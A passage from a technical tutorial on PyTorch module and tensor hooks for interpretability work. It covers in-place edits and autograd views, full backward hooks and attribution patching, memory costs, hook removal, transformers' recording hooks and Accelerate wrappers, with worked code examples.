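    out.register_hook(lambda grad, n=len(shape): print(n, "dimensions"))
    out += inp
    out.sum().backward()
# 2 dimensions
```

The hook fired for the 2D input but not for the 3D input, the shape transformers use. When the user wrote `out = out + inp` instead, it fired for the 3D input too.

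ezyang's *Autograd and Mutation*, a post from March 2026, explains how autograd handles in-place edits. Each tensor's `grad_fn` attribute points to the node for the operation that produced the tensor. Autograd treats an edit such as `y.mul_(2)` as if the program had computed a new tensor, `y2 = y * 2`, and used `y2` from then on. It adds a node for the multiplication and changes `y.grad_fn` to point to it. The old node stays in the graph behind the new one, so gradients still pass through it.

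Views need more work. After `v = y[0]`, the edit `v.mul_(2)` changes part of `y` as well:

1. Autograd gives the base tensor, `y`, a new node called `CopySlices`. It stands for taking the slice out, multiplying it and putting it back.
2. It then gives `v` a new node that takes the slice from the updated `y`.
3. The old node for `v` is now on no path from the final result, unless the program had already used `v` in another computation.

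If there are other views of `y`, autograd updates them only when the program next uses them.

A tensor hook stays attached to the node that was in `grad_fn` when the user registered it. In the 2D case, that node is still on the backward path after the edit, so the hook fires and receives the gradient for the value before the edit. In the 3D case, a reply in the thread explains that the linear layer's output is a view of another tensor. The `+=` takes the old view node off the backward path, so the hook doesn't fire.

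Whether an output is a view may depend on the PyTorch version and on details such as whether the layer has a bias. The attribute `output._base` is `None` if the output isn't a differentiable view.

If the researcher controls the code, the simplest fix is to register the tensor hook after the last in-place edit, though it then receives the gradient for the edited value. When the in-place addition is inside a model, a forward hook can hand the model a copy instead:

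```python
def watch_gradient(module, args, output):
    new = output.clone()
    new.register_hook(lambda grad: print("gradient:", grad.shape))
    return new
```

The clone is not a view, so its node stays on the path when the model runs `+=` on it. If the hook doesn't return the clone, the clone doesn't contribute to the model's result and never gets a gradient.

Older versions of PyTorch had a related bug. If a user registered a hook on a tensor, edited the tensor in place and then registered another hook, PyTorch could produce wrong results without raising an error. *Recent autograd hooks improvements* reports the fix.

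### When to clone, detach or return a new tensor

A hook that saves values for later should use `detach().clone()`, and a hook that edits values should return a new tensor. `detach()` alone is enough only if the hook finishes with the values before it returns, for example by computing their mean and storing it as a Python number.

To edit a few positions, the hook can clone the output, change the clone and return it:

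```python
def edit_position_5(module, args, output):
    new = output.clone()
    new[:, 5:6] += vector
    return new
```

Autograd keeps its own reference to the original tensor, so editing the clone can't damage a saved value.

The table lists memory use for one prompt of 2,000 tokens in a model of width 4,096. In bfloat16, each number takes two bytes, so the residual stream at one point takes about 16 MB.

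| Purpose | Code in the hook | Extra memory |
|---|---|---|
| Save all tokens | `output.detach().clone()` | 16 MB for as long as the copy exists |
| Save the last token | `output[:, -1].detach().clone()` | 8 KB |
| Save the last token without a copy | `output[:, -1].detach()` | no new memory, but all 16 MB stay in use |
| Edit by returning a new tensor | `return output + vector` | 16 MB, usually for a short time |
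| Edit in place | `output.add_(vector)` | none for the result |

Cloning a slice can save a lot of memory, because even a small view keeps the whole underlying tensor allocated. Saving the last token across 32 blocks takes about 260 KB with `clone()` and can take more than 500 MB without it. Leaving out `detach()` can use far more memory when gradients are on, because the saved tensor also keeps its graph, along with any tensors the graph saved for the backward pass.

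Editing in place saves less memory than the table suggests. When gradients aren't tracked, PyTorch can reuse the old tensor's memory as soon as nothing refers to it, so returning a new tensor usually adds 16 MB to peak memory in total, not 16 MB per block. PyTorch discourages in-place operations in most cases for this reason, and it doesn't allow them on the inputs or outputs of a module that has a full backward hook. An in-place edit is still a reasonable way to change every alias at once, as in the pre-hook on `norm2`, if the researcher has checked which other variables share the tensor.

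## Reading gradients with full backward hooks

A researcher has to register a full backward hook before the forward pass, because PyTorch sets up gradient capture during the module call. The forward pass then has to produce a score to differentiate, which must be a single number, such as the logit of one token. Calling `score.backward()` starts the backward pass from that score.

### How PyTorch captures the gradients

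The capture code is in a class named `BackwardHook`. In the source of PyTorch 2.6.0, which the Linux distribution Debian publishes, it works as follows:

1. Before `forward`, PyTorch passes the tensors among the positional inputs through an identity function. Their values stay the same, but autograd's graph gets a new node.
2. After `forward` and the forward hooks, PyTorch does the same with the tensors in the output.
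3. In the backward pass, the gradients reach the output's node first, and PyTorch stores them as `grad_output`.
4. The gradients then go back through the module's own operations to the input's node. PyTorch now has `grad_input` as well and calls the hook.

The names are easy to mix up, since `grad_output` is what the module receives in the backward pass and `grad_input` is what it passes on. There is also a full backward pre-hook, which runs at step 3:

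| Registration | PyTorch calls | A returned tuple replaces |
|---|---|---|
| `register_full_backward_pre_hook(hook)` | `hook(module, grad_output)` | the gradients at the output, before they enter the module |
| `register_full_backward_hook(hook)` | `hook(module, grad_input, grad_output)` | the gradients at the input, before they go to earlier modules |

Returning `None` leaves the gradients unchanged. Otherwise the hook must return a tuple with one item per gradient, even if there is only one. PyTorch compares the length of the return value with the number of gradients, and the length of a bare tensor is its batch size.

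Backward pre-hooks arrived in PyTorch 2.0.0 with a bug, and the forum thread *Linear layer can not register backward pre hook* recommends 2.0.1 instead.

### Gradients in the example block

The following function registers a full backward hook on every module and prints `grad_output`, then `grad_input`. The input must require gradients because the example block has no trainable parameters.

```python
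x = torch.tensor([[[4.0]]], requires_grad=True)

def number(grads):
    return grads[0].item() if grads and grads[0] is not None else grads

def show(name):
    def hook(module, grad_input, grad_output):
        print(name, number(grad_output), number(grad_input))
    return hook

def show_gradients(model, run):
    handles = [m.register_full_backward_hook(show(name or "block"))
               for name, m in model.named_modules()]
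    try:
        run().sum().backward()
    finally:
        for handle in handles:
            handle.remove()

show_gradients(block, lambda: block(x))
# mlp 1.0 2.0
# norm2 2.0 2.0
# attn 3.0 1.5
# norm1 1.5 1.5
# block 1.0 4.5
```

The block's output is the score here, so its gradient is 1. The MLP's output is added directly into the final sum, so its gradient is also 1. The MLP multiplies its input by 2, so the gradient at that input is 2. The block as a whole turns 4 into 18, a factor of 4.5. The block's hook fires last, even though its `grad_output` is available first, because PyTorch must compute the gradient at the block's input before calling the hook.

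The gradient of the mid-block stream is 3, with 1 coming through the direct path to the final sum and 2 through the MLP. Attention's `grad_output` is also 3 because the block adds attention's output to the stream. The `grad_input` of `norm2` is 2 because it excludes the direct path.

These numbers match the earlier edits, where adding 1 to attention's output, the input of `norm2` and the MLP's output raised the result by 3, 2 and 1 respectively. The gradient at a point in the stream is therefore the `grad_output` of the module whose output you would edit to change that point. For the stream just after attention, this is `grad_output[0]` at `self_attn` in Llama and at `post_attention_layernorm` in Gemma 2.

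Attribution patching uses one backward pass to estimate the effects of many edits, so reading the wrong gradient makes those estimates wrong. Each estimate is the change in an activation times its gradient. Raising the mid-block stream from 6 to 10 has an estimated effect of 4 × 3 = 12, which gives the correct result of 30. With the gradient from `norm2`, the estimate would be 4 × 2 = 8 and the result 26. In a real model, even the right gradient gives only an approximation, which tends to get worse as the edit gets larger.

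If a model calls a module several times, the hook fires once per call, starting with the last call. In the looped model that runs one block twice, the hook first receives a `grad_output` of 1 and a `grad_input` of 4.5, then a `grad_output` of 4.5 and a `grad_input` of 20.25. A list of these gradients is in the opposite order from the activations in `CallRecorder`, so pairing the two lists item by item would match activations with the wrong gradients.

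### Which gradients a returned value changes

A pre-hook's return value affects the module's own weights, while a full backward hook's return value affects only what comes before the module. The block with trainable factors shows the difference:

```python
def double_output_grad(module, grad_output):
    return (grad_output[0] * 2,)

def double_input_grad(module, grad_input, grad_output):
    return (grad_input[0] * 2,)

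mlp = learned.mlp
for register, hook in [
    (mlp.register_full_backward_pre_hook, double_output_grad),
    (mlp.register_full_backward_hook, double_input_grad),
]:
    learned.zero_grad()
    handle = register(hook)
    learned(x).sum().backward()
    handle.remove()
    print(mlp.factor.grad.item(), learned.attn.factor.grad.item())
# 12.0 20.0
# 6.0 20.0
```

Without a hook, the gradient is 6 for the MLP's factor and 12 for attention's. Either hook raises the gradient that the MLP passes back from 2 to 4, so the mid-block stream's gradient is 5 and the gradient for attention's factor is 4 × 5 = 20. Only the pre-hook changes the gradient for the MLP's factor, doubling it to 12.

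Both kinds of backward hook have global versions. A forum reply in *Register full backward hook vs. register module full backward hook* uses a global hook to multiply the gradient at a linear layer's input by 100. The hook first asserts that it is running on that layer.

### Inputs and outputs that the hook misses

PyTorch captures only positional inputs. The example block that passes attention's input by keyword gives:

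```python
show_gradients(kw_block, lambda: kw_block(x))
# mlp 1.0 2.0
# norm2 2.0 2.0
# attn 3.0 ()
# norm1 1.5 1.5
# block 1.0 4.5
```

The hook on `attn` fires, but its `grad_input` is an empty tuple, so `grad_input[0]` would raise an `IndexError`. Llama's `self_attn` has the same problem. The missing gradient is available as the `grad_output` of the norm just before attention, because only attention uses the norm's output. If a call mixes positional and keyword arguments, `grad_input` has entries only for the positional ones.

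`grad_input` and `grad_output` contain `None` in place of a gradient for any non-tensor input or output. If an attention module returns its result and `None`, its `grad_output` has the form `(gradient, None)`, and a hook that loops over the tuple has to skip the second item.

PyTorch also looks for tensors only at the top level of the output. If a module returns a ModelOutput, a dictionary or a list, PyTorch finds no tensor there and never calls the hook. The newer source from DeepTab warns about this during the forward pass with the message "module output should be a Tensor or a tuple of Tensors". A tuple whose tensors are all inside another tuple passes that check, so PyTorch skips the hook without a warning.

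Full backward hooks on `llama` and `llama.model` don't fire because both return dataclasses. A hook on `llama.lm_head`, which computes the logits, receives their gradient as `grad_output`. A hook on `llama.model.norm` receives the gradient of `last_hidden_state` in the same way.

### When no input requires gradients

The first module of a language model takes token IDs, which are integers and can't have gradients. According to the firing rules in DeepTab's copy, the hook then fires when the gradients at the module's output are ready. The block with trainable factors and an ordinary input shows what this changes:

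```python
plain = torch.tensor([[[4.0]]])
show_gradients(learned, lambda: learned(plain))
# block 1.0 (None,)
# mlp 1.0 2.0
# norm2 2.0 2.0
# attn 3.0 (None,)
```

The block's hook now fires first instead of last. Code that combines the children's gradients in the parent's hook would work on the earlier input but not on this one, because the children's gradients haven't been stored yet. Trying to replace `grad_input` in the block's hook causes a `RuntimeError` because there is no gradient to replace. The same applies to modules such as `kw_block.attn`, whose inputs are all keyword arguments.

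The hook on `norm1` doesn't fire, since neither its input nor its output requires gradients. This is common in interpretability work, where researchers often freeze all the weights to save memory. If nothing in the model requires gradients, `backward()` raises an error. In the `transformers` library, calling `model.enable_input_require_grads()` makes the embeddings require gradients, so the hooks on all later blocks fire.

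Under `torch.no_grad()`, PyTorch skips the identity functions, so the hook does not fire. This case used to raise an error, which the 2021 post on PyTorch's developer forum lists as something to fix, and the 2.6.0 source no longer raises it. The `generate` method in transformers turns gradients off, so backward hooks never fire during generation. To get gradients for generated text, the researcher has to run the finished text through the model in an ordinary forward pass.

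### When the backward pass bypasses the input or output

PyTorch skips the hook if gradients reach a module's input without having gone through its output. This happens when the backward pass starts from a value inside the module:

```python
def start_at_mid():
    found = {}
    handle = block.norm2.register_forward_pre_hook(
        lambda module, args: found.update(mid=args[0]))
    block(x)
    handle.remove()
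    return found["mid"]

show_gradients(block, start_at_mid)
# attn 1.0 0.5
# norm1 0.5 0.5
```

The MLP and `norm2` come after the mid-block stream, so no gradient reaches them. The gradient at the block's input is 1.5, but the block's hook doesn't fire because the block's output wasn't part of the backward pass. The developer post describes a different plan, in which the hook would still run, with `None` in place of the missing gradients. If code relied on that description, the hook call it depends on would never happen.

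The same problem is less obvious with a tensor saved by a forward hook. Suppose a researcher saves the output of `layers[5]`, computes a probe's loss from it, and calls `backward()` on the loss. The full backward hook on `layers[5]` doesn't fire, although those on earlier layers do. The forward hook ran before PyTorch passed the output through its identity function, so the backward pass from the saved tensor skips the node that records `grad_output`. A forward pre-hook on `layers[6]` receives the tensor after that step, and a backward pass from there does trigger the hook.

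The opposite can happen with `torch.autograd.grad`, which computes gradients only for the tensors that the user names:

```python
torch.autograd.grad(learned(x).sum(), learned.mlp.factor)
```

PyTorch can compute this gradient without going back to the MLP's input, so a full backward hook on the MLP doesn't fire. A backward pre-hook does fire, because the gradient still passes through the MLP's output.

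The number of times a backward hook fires should be checked, just as for a forward hook. Checkpointing and `torch.compile` can also change when backward hooks run, so the count should come from the same kind of run as the experiment.

### Errors from in-place operations

The identity functions return views, so a module with a full backward hook gets views of its inputs, and its caller gets views of its outputs. If the model edits one of these views in place, PyTorch raises an error to prevent wrong gradients, because autograd can't combine the edit with the identity function's own backward step.

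In the forum thread *Get RuntimeError when using `register_full_backward_hook`*, a user of PyTorch 1.10 wanted a gradient from `features[15]` in VGG16, an image classifier. That module is a ReLU that overwrites its input. With the hook in place, the forward pass stopped with the message that an output of `BackwardHookFunctionBackward` "is a view and is being modified inplace". Replacing the module with an ordinary `nn.ReLU()` solved it. For a model with many such modules, a loop can do the same:

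```python
for module in model.modules():
    if isinstance(module, nn.ReLU):
        module.inplace = False
```

The in-place operation can also be in the parent's code. `InPlaceBlock` from the previous section runs `hidden += residual` on attention's output. This line works without hooks but fails when `attn` has a full backward hook. The fix given in the error message is to clone the output of the identity function. Returning a clone from a forward hook doesn't help, because PyTorch applies the identity function after the forward hooks. The researcher has to change the parent's code to `hidden = hidden + residual` or use a tensor hook instead.

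Two hooks can conflict in this way even if the model has no in-place operations. If `layers[5]` has a full backward hook, a forward pre-hook on `layers[6]` that edits its input in place raises the same error. Returning a new tensor from the pre-hook avoids it.

### The older `register_backward_hook`

Older code uses `register_backward_hook`, which PyTorch has deprecated because it often reports the wrong gradients. According to the developer post, it finds the first tensor in the module's output that has a `grad_fn` and attaches the hook to that `grad_fn` node. The hook therefore receives gradients for the inputs and outputs of only the module's last operation. These values are correct for a module that consists of a single operation, such as `Conv2d`, but not for most others.

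On the example block, the last operation is the addition of the MLP's output:

```python
old = Block()
handle = old.register_backward_hook(
    lambda module, grad_input, grad_output:
        print([g.item() for g in grad_input]))
old(x).sum().backward()     # [1.0, 1.0]
handle.remove()
```

The block has one input, with a gradient of 4.5, but the hook reports two gradients of 1, one for each term of the final sum. In a real model, both would have the shape of the residual stream, so a researcher could easily mistake the first for the gradient at the block's input.

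A user in *Understanding of Backward Hook* noticed the problem on PyTorch 1.7.1, when the last linear layer of a small network had one input but three input gradients. These were probably the gradients of the bias, the input and the weight matrix, which a linear layer combines in one operation. Someone replied that these hooks had been "broken forever" for such models.

Current versions warn that the hook "will be missing some grad_input" if the module runs several operations. In *Register_full_backward_hook returns None*, a user switched to the full hook and got no gradients. On PyTorch 1.8.1, the full hook on part of AlexNet, another image classifier, was never called, so a variable it should have overwritten kept its initial value of 1234. The same test worked on a development build of 1.9.

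Two differences remain in the newer source. The old hook checks inside dictionaries, so it fires on modules that return a ModelOutput, but the full hook doesn't fire on them. A module also can't have both kinds. Registering one sets a flag that `handle.remove()` doesn't reset, so registering a full hook on a module that once had an old one raises an error. The code above uses a new block for this reason.

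### Tensor hooks and `retain_grad`

A forward hook or pre-hook can also ask for the gradient of one particular tensor. It can register a tensor hook with `register_hook`, or it can call `retain_grad()`, which makes PyTorch store the gradient in the tensor's `.grad` attribute. Both work on any tensor in the graph, including one that the module received by keyword or returned in a dataclass:

```python
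def watch_logits(module, args, output):
    output.logits.register_hook(lambda grad: print(grad.shape))

handle = llama.register_forward_hook(watch_logits)
```

Both give the gradient through every use of the tensor, whereas `grad_input` covers only one module's use. This makes them a convenient way to get the gradient of the mid-block stream, since a pre-hook on `norm2` receives that very tensor:

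```python
kept = {}

def keep_mid(module, args):
    args[0].retain_grad()
    kept["mid"] = args[0]

handle = block.norm2.register_forward_pre_hook(keep_mid)
block(x).sum().backward()
handle.remove()
print(kept["mid"].item(), kept["mid"].grad.item())   # 6.0 3.0
```

The value and its gradient are now in one place, ready for attribution patching. The same code works on `post_attention_layernorm` in Llama.

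It matters that `keep_mid` is a pre-hook. A forward hook on `norm2` would normally get the same tensor in `args[0]`, but if the module also has a full backward hook, `args[0]` is the view from the identity function:

```python
def watch_input(module, args, output):
    args[0].register_hook(lambda grad: print(grad.item()))

norm2 = block.norm2
a = norm2.register_forward_hook(watch_input)
block(x).sum().backward()                             # 3.0

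b = norm2.register_full_backward_hook(lambda *args: None)
block(x).sum().backward()                             # 2.0
a.remove()
b.remove()
```

The second hook does nothing with the gradients, but adding it changes what the first one prints. Only `norm2` uses the view, so the view's gradient doesn't include the direct path's contribution.

Where a tensor hook is registered also determines whether its changes reach a full backward hook. The thread on backward pre-hooks suggests registering a tensor hook on the module's output after the call, as in `out = model(a)` followed by `out.register_hook(fn)`. If `fn` doubles the gradient, the module's full backward hook receives the doubled value. If a forward hook registers `fn` instead, the doubling happens after PyTorch has recorded `grad_output`, so the full backward hook receives the original gradient.

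Tensor hooks fail more visibly than module hooks. Calling `register_hook` or `retain_grad()` on a tensor that doesn't require gradients immediately raises an error, so a researcher who has left `torch.no_grad()` on will find out during the forward pass. The main drawback of tensor hooks is that each forward pass creates new tensors, so the hooks have to be set up again every time. A forward hook can do this automatically.

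| Purpose | Best choice |
|---|---|
| Gradients at both ends of a module, through that module alone | full backward hook |
| Changing the gradients that a module's weights receive | full backward pre-hook |
| A keyword input, a dataclass field, or a module in a model with in-place operations | tensor hook |
| Gradients of many tensors, reduced to a few numbers each | tensor hook |
| An activation together with its gradient | `retain_grad()` |

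The last two rows differ in memory use. A tensor hook can compute a norm or a mean as each gradient arrives, then discard the gradient. With `retain_grad()`, the full gradient stays in memory as long as its tensor does, so code that stores every layer's activations in a dictionary should empty it after each prompt.

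## Removing hooks after an experiment

Every module keeps its hooks in dictionaries, and a hook stays there until something deletes its entry, usually a call to `handle.remove()`. The hook remains after the function or notebook cell that registered it finishes. A forgotten steering hook can therefore change the next experiment on the same model, and a forgotten hook that saves activations keeps using memory.

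### Lost handles and stacked hooks

According to Debian's *hooks.py*, the PyTorch 2.6 source file that defines handles, a handle contains an ID number and a weak reference to the module's hook dictionary. The weak reference doesn't keep the dictionary in memory. Calling `remove()` deletes the entry with that ID, and calling it again does nothing. The dictionary holds the hook function but not the handle, so overwriting or deleting the handle variable leaves the hook in place.

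PyTorch also doesn't check whether a function is already in the dictionary. Suppose a notebook cell registers a steering hook of strength 2, and the researcher runs the cell three times:

```python
x = torch.tensor([[[4.0]]])

def steer_by_2(module, args, output):
    return output + 2

for _ in range(3):              # three runs of the same cell
    handle = block.register_forward_hook(steer_by_2)

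print(block(x).item())          # 24.0
handle.remove()
print(block(x).item())          # 22.0
```

The block returns 24 instead of 20 because the three hooks together steer by 6. `handle` refers only to the last one, so removing it leaves a steering strength of 4. Rerunning the cell with a different strength would add another hook to the existing ones, so a plot of effect against strength would show running totals.

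The other two handles no longer exist, but the hooks can still be found by name:

```python
for key, hook in list(block._forward_hooks.items()):
    if getattr(hook, "__name__", "") == "steer_by_2":
        del block._forward_hooks[key]

print(block(x).item())          # 18.0
```

Comparing names works better here than `hook is steer_by_2` because rerunning the notebook cell that defines the hook creates a new function object with the same name.

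Some libraries leave removing hooks to the user. For example, DetoxAI has a function that adds a vector to chosen layers and returns a list of handles, which the caller should keep, according to its documentation. If the caller ignores the return value, the hooks stay on the model.

### Memory held by saving hooks

Saving the residual stream at 32 layers of a model with width 4,096 takes 512 MiB for a 2,048-token prompt in 16-bit precision. If the hooks append to a list and are never removed, each later pass of the same length adds another 512 MiB, and 40 such passes add 20 GiB. The program may then run out of memory during a later experiment that doesn't need to save any activations.

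*Model hooks*, a page in the fastai library's documentation, gives two reasons to remove hooks, which are to free memory and to stop the hooks from running again on the next input. But removing a hook frees its saved tensors only if nothing else refers to them. If a variable in the notebook still refers to a list of those tensors, the researcher has to clear the list too.

If a function creates both the list and the hook, the hook holds its own reference to the list, so deleting the notebook's variable does not free the list's memory while the hook is on the model. If the list is a global variable, such as `saved` in the examples, the hook looks up its name on each call. Running `saved = []` again therefore makes the old hook append to the new list. If the same cell also registers a second hook, the new list will contain every activation twice.

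On a GPU, `torch.cuda.memory_allocated()` shows whether the tensors are gone. The figure in `nvidia-smi` may stay high because PyTorch keeps freed memory for later use.

### What copying and saving do to hooks

| Operation | Effect on module hooks |
|---|---|
| `torch.save(model.state_dict(), path)` | leaves them out |
| `model.save_pretrained(path)` in transformers | leaves them out |
| `model.load_state_dict(...)` | leaves the model's current hooks in place |
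| `copy.deepcopy(model)` | copies them |
| `torch.save(model, path)` | saves them, or fails if Python can't save the function |

A state dict contains parameters and buffers but no forward or backward hooks, so loading the original weights into a hooked model leaves the hooks in place. Loading the weights into a new model object restores the original behaviour.

A deep copy carries the hooks along, and the original handle doesn't work on the copy:

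```python
import copy

saved.clear()
handle = block.mlp.register_forward_hook(save_output)
twin = copy.deepcopy(block)
handle.remove()

block(x)
print(len(saved))               # 0
twin(x)
print(len(saved))               # 1
```

Python doesn't duplicate ordinary functions in a deep copy, so the copied model's hook is the same `save_output` function and writes to the same list. If the hook had edited the module's output instead of saving it, a researcher who made the copy as an unedited baseline would have had two edited models.

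The simplest solution is to copy the model before registering any hooks. If hooks are already registered, `twin, twin_handle = copy.deepcopy((block, handle))` copies the block and the handle together, so that `twin_handle` refers to the twin's hook dictionary.

If a hook is a method of an object, however, deep-copying the module also copies the object. `CallRecorder` registers its method `save`, so the copy includes a second recorder and every tensor in its list. This can double the memory in use, and no variable in the notebook points to the second recorder.

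When `torch.save` saves a whole model, Python stores an ordinary hook function by name, without its code. Saving fails with an error if the hook is a lambda or a function defined inside another function, because Python can't look those up by name. A hook defined at the top level of a script can be saved, but whoever loads the file needs a function with the same name in the same module. If that function has changed since the model was saved, the loaded model uses the new version. Saving only the state dict avoids these problems.

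### Removing hooks when the code fails

A handle can remove its own hook at the end of a `with` statement:

```python
with block.register_forward_hook(steer_by_2):
    print(block(x).item())      # 20.0
print(block(x).item())          # 18.0
```

Python calls the handle's `__exit__` method on leaving the `with` block, even after an exception, and that method calls `remove()`. Without this protection, an exception between registration and removal leaves the hook behind:

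```python
def unguarded(value):
    handle = block.register_forward_hook(steer_by_2)
    result = block(value)
    handle.remove()
    return result

try:
    unguarded("four")           # raises a TypeError
except TypeError:
    pass

print(block(x).item())          # 20.0
block._forward_hooks.clear()    # safe here: the block has no other hooks
```

If an exception stops the function before it reaches `handle.remove()`, the hook stays on the model and the local variable `handle` is lost. The exception often comes from running out of memory or from the researcher stopping a slow cell. Running the cell again then adds a second hook.

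For several hooks, a context manager can collect the handles and remove them all in a `finally` clause:

```python
from contextlib import contextmanager

@contextmanager
def hooked(*pairs):
    handles = []
    try:
        for register, hook in pairs:
            handles.append(register(hook))
        yield handles
    finally:
        for handle in handles:
            handle.remove()

try:
    with hooked((block.register_forward_hook, steer_by_2),
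                (block.mlp.register_forward_hook, save_output)):
        block("four")
except TypeError:
    pass

print(block(x).item())          # 18.0
```

The registrations have to be inside the `try`. If they came before it and the tenth failed, perhaps because of a misspelled module name, the first nine hooks would stay on the model. In the call above, Python looks up `block.mlp` before `hooked` starts, so a wrong name there raises an error before any hook is registered. TDHook, an interpretability library, has a method that undoes a partly entered context and still runs the remaining clean-up steps if one fails. Python's `contextlib.ExitStack` does the same for a list of handles.

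According to TransformerLens' *The Hook System*, hooks added inside `with model.hooks(...)` are removed automatically when the block exits. *TDHook* (Poupart, 2025) describes a run context that also removes its hooks automatically.

The `with` block should contain everything that needs the hooks, including the backward pass if the model uses gradient checkpointing and the hook edits activations. If a Python generator yields results from inside the block and the caller stops iterating early, the hooks stay on until Python closes the generator.

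### Hooks that stay on but do nothing

An experiment that alternates between edited and unedited runs can also leave its hooks in place and switch them off for the unedited runs. llm-compressor, a library for making language models smaller, does this with the `HooksMixin` class. In vLLM's *llmcompressor.modifiers.utils.hooks*, this class wraps each hook in a function that first checks a shared flag. Inside `with HooksMixin.disable_hooks():`, the wrapper returns `None` without running the hook, which leaves the module's output unchanged. Hooks whose handles are passed in the `keep` argument still run. A separate method, `remove_hooks()`, takes hooks off the model.

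Disabling hooks instead of removing them preserves their order and avoids having to register them again. But leaving a nested `disable_hooks` context re-enables every hook for the rest of the outer context, although the documentation describes nested contexts as combining their `keep` arguments. The documentation's example also passes `keep` a list, which would raise a `TypeError` because the code needs a set. `disable_hooks` only works when called on `HooksMixin` itself, because calling it on a subclass sets a flag on the subclass, which the hooks never read.

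The nesting problem disappears if the context manager restores the previous value instead of always switching the hooks on:

```python
switch = {"on": True}

@contextmanager
def hooks_off():
    previous = switch["on"]
    switch["on"] = False
    try:
        yield
    finally:
        switch["on"] = previous

def switchable(module, args, output):
    if switch["on"]:
        return output + 2
```

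A disabled hook stays in the module's dictionary and can still affect how the model runs. It keeps PyTorch's encoder layer off its fused path, and a full backward hook still makes in-place operations fail. The first effect is useful when comparing edited and unedited runs, because both then use the same code. It is better to remove the hooks before an unrelated experiment.

### Recording hooks in transformers

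Some of the hooks on a model come from the transformers library, which now uses them to collect the values for `output_hidden_states` and `output_attentions`.

Cyrilvallez (2026), in *[core] Faster and thread-safe check_model_inputs implementation*, explains that, to collect outputs, the library used to replace the `forward` methods of the relevant modules during each call and restore them afterwards. If two threads ran the same model, each replaced the other's methods, which mixed up the collected outputs and leaked memory. The new version installs its hooks once, when a user first asks for these outputs. The hooks then stay on the model but do nothing unless a call requests outputs again. Each thread collects its own values, except under `torch.compile`, where this separation doesn't work. In a test on Llama 3.1 8B, a small forward pass without recording took 33.3 milliseconds, compared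 with 33.7 before the change. The change came out in version 5.2.0, whose release notes are available as *New Model additions*.

#### Whether `hidden_states` shows an edit

Suppose a forward hook on `layers[5]` returns an edited tensor. Whether `hidden_states[6]` contains the edit depends on how the installed release collects it:

| transformers version | What collects a Llama layer's output | Edit visible in `hidden_states[6]` |
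|---|---|---|
| before 4.54 | the model's own loop, after the layer call | yes |
| 4.54 to 5.1 | a replaced `forward` method, before any forward hook | no |
| 5.2 and later | a forward hook | only if the researcher's hook runs first |

The last row follows from PyTorch's rule that forward hooks run in order of registration, provided that transformers registers its own hooks without `prepend=True`. This small model imitates the mechanism:

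```python
class RecordingModel(TinyModel):
    def __init__(self, *blocks):
        super().__init__(*blocks)
        self.installed = False
        self.record = None                  # None means dormant

    def save(self, module, args, output):
        if self.record is not None:
            self.record.append(output)

    def states(self, x):
        if not self.installed:
            for layer in self.layers:
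                layer.register_forward_hook(self.save)
            self.installed = True
        self.record = []
        self(x)
        found, self.record = self.record, None
        return [value.item() for value in found]

for record_first in (False, True):
    model = RecordingModel(Block(), Block())
    if record_first:
        model.states(x)
    model.layers[0].register_forward_hook(add_to_output)
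    print(model.states(x))
# [19.0, 85.5]
# [18.0, 85.5]
```

The edit changes the first block's output from 18 to 19, and the second block always receives 19. But if the model has already recorded its hidden states at least once when the researcher registers the edit, later records show 18 for the first block's output. A notebook cell that requested hidden states earlier can therefore change what an unrelated later cell reports, even though the model's answers stay the same.

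Registering the edit with `prepend=True` makes it run before the recording hooks, whichever was registered first, so the record contains what the next layer receives. To record the layer's original output instead, the researcher can request hidden states once and then register the edit without `prepend=True`. An in-place edit may appear in the record even if the recording hook runs first, because the recorder stores the tensor itself, not a copy.

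All of this depends on the library's internals, so it is worth checking on the installed version. A hook that saves the layer's output, registered after both the editing hook and the first recorded run, captures the tensor that the next layer receives. That tensor should equal `hidden_states[6]` if the record includes the edit.

#### Clearing every hook

Some clean-up code empties the dictionaries directly, which also deletes the recording hooks:

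```python
model.layers[0]._forward_hooks.clear()
print(model.states(x))          # [81.0]
```

Clearing `_forward_hooks` on the first block removes the edit, but it also removes the hook that records that block's output. The example model still treats its hooks as installed and doesn't install them again, so entry 0 now holds the second block's output. Transformers also installs its hooks only once, so clearing `_forward_hooks` on one of its models will probably break later recording in the same way. A quick way to check is to confirm that `hidden_states` still has one more entry than the model has layers. Reloading the model is the safest repair.

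Recording can also fail on layers that the researcher has replaced. The library looks for modules of particular classes, and Hugging Face warns that its hooks never fire on a custom class it doesn't recognize. The researcher can register the custom class and the class it replaces with `register_patch_mapping`. `from_pretrained` then updates the recording settings automatically, but a model built directly from a configuration also needs a call to `patch_output_recorders(model)`. A layer swapped in after the first recorded run would also lack a recording hook.

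### Accelerate's wrappers

Accelerate, another Hugging Face library, lets a large model run across several GPUs or keep some of its weights in CPU memory or on disk. It calls its mechanism "hooks" too, but these aren't PyTorch hooks. Accelerate replaces a module's `forward` method with a wrapper that moves the inputs and weights to the right device, runs the original method, and moves offloaded weights away again. PyTorch hooks run outside that wrapper:

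```python
def wrap(module):
    original = module.forward

    def wrapper(*args, **kwargs):
        print("wrapper: before")
        output = original(*args, **kwargs)
        print("wrapper: after")
        return output

    module.forward = wrapper

wrapped = Block()
wrap(wrapped)
wrapped.register_forward_pre_hook(lambda *args: print("pre-hook"))
wrapped.register_forward_hook(lambda *args: print("forward hook"))
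wrapped(x)
# pre-hook
# wrapper: before
# wrapper: after
# forward hook
```

A pre-hook may therefore receive an input that is still on the previous layer's GPU. If it adds a steering vector stored on this layer's GPU, PyTorch raises a device mismatch error. Using `vector.to(args[0].device)` in a pre-hook, or `vector.to(output.device)` in a forward hook, avoids the error. Weights that Accelerate offloads are available only while the wrapper runs, so a hook that reads `module.weight` gets a placeholder without values.

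Accelerate wraps a module's `forward` method, so clearing `_forward_hooks` doesn't affect its wrapper. But if an experiment replaced `forward`, undoing that with `del block.mlp.forward` also removes the wrapper, and the module may then run on the wrong device or without its weights. Saving the old value of `block.mlp.forward` before replacing it and assigning it back afterwards preserves the wrapper. Modules with an Accelerate wrapper have an attribute named `_hf_hook`.

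### The before-and-after test

A clean-up test has two parts: listing the hooks that remain and comparing the model's output with a run from before the experiment. This function lists hooks on every module, as well as global hooks, whose dictionaries are in PyTorch's `module.py`:

```python
from torch.nn.modules import module as module_file

KINDS = ("_forward_pre_hooks", "_forward_hooks",
         "_backward_pre_hooks", "_backward_hooks")

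def list_hooks(model):
    places = [(name or "model", "", m) for name, m in model.named_modules()]
    places.append(("global", "_global", module_file))
    return {(name, kind, key, getattr(hook, "__name__", repr(hook)))
            for name, prefix, place in places
            for kind in KINDS
            for key, hook in getattr(place, prefix + kind).items()}

hooks_before = list_hooks(block)
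before = block(x)

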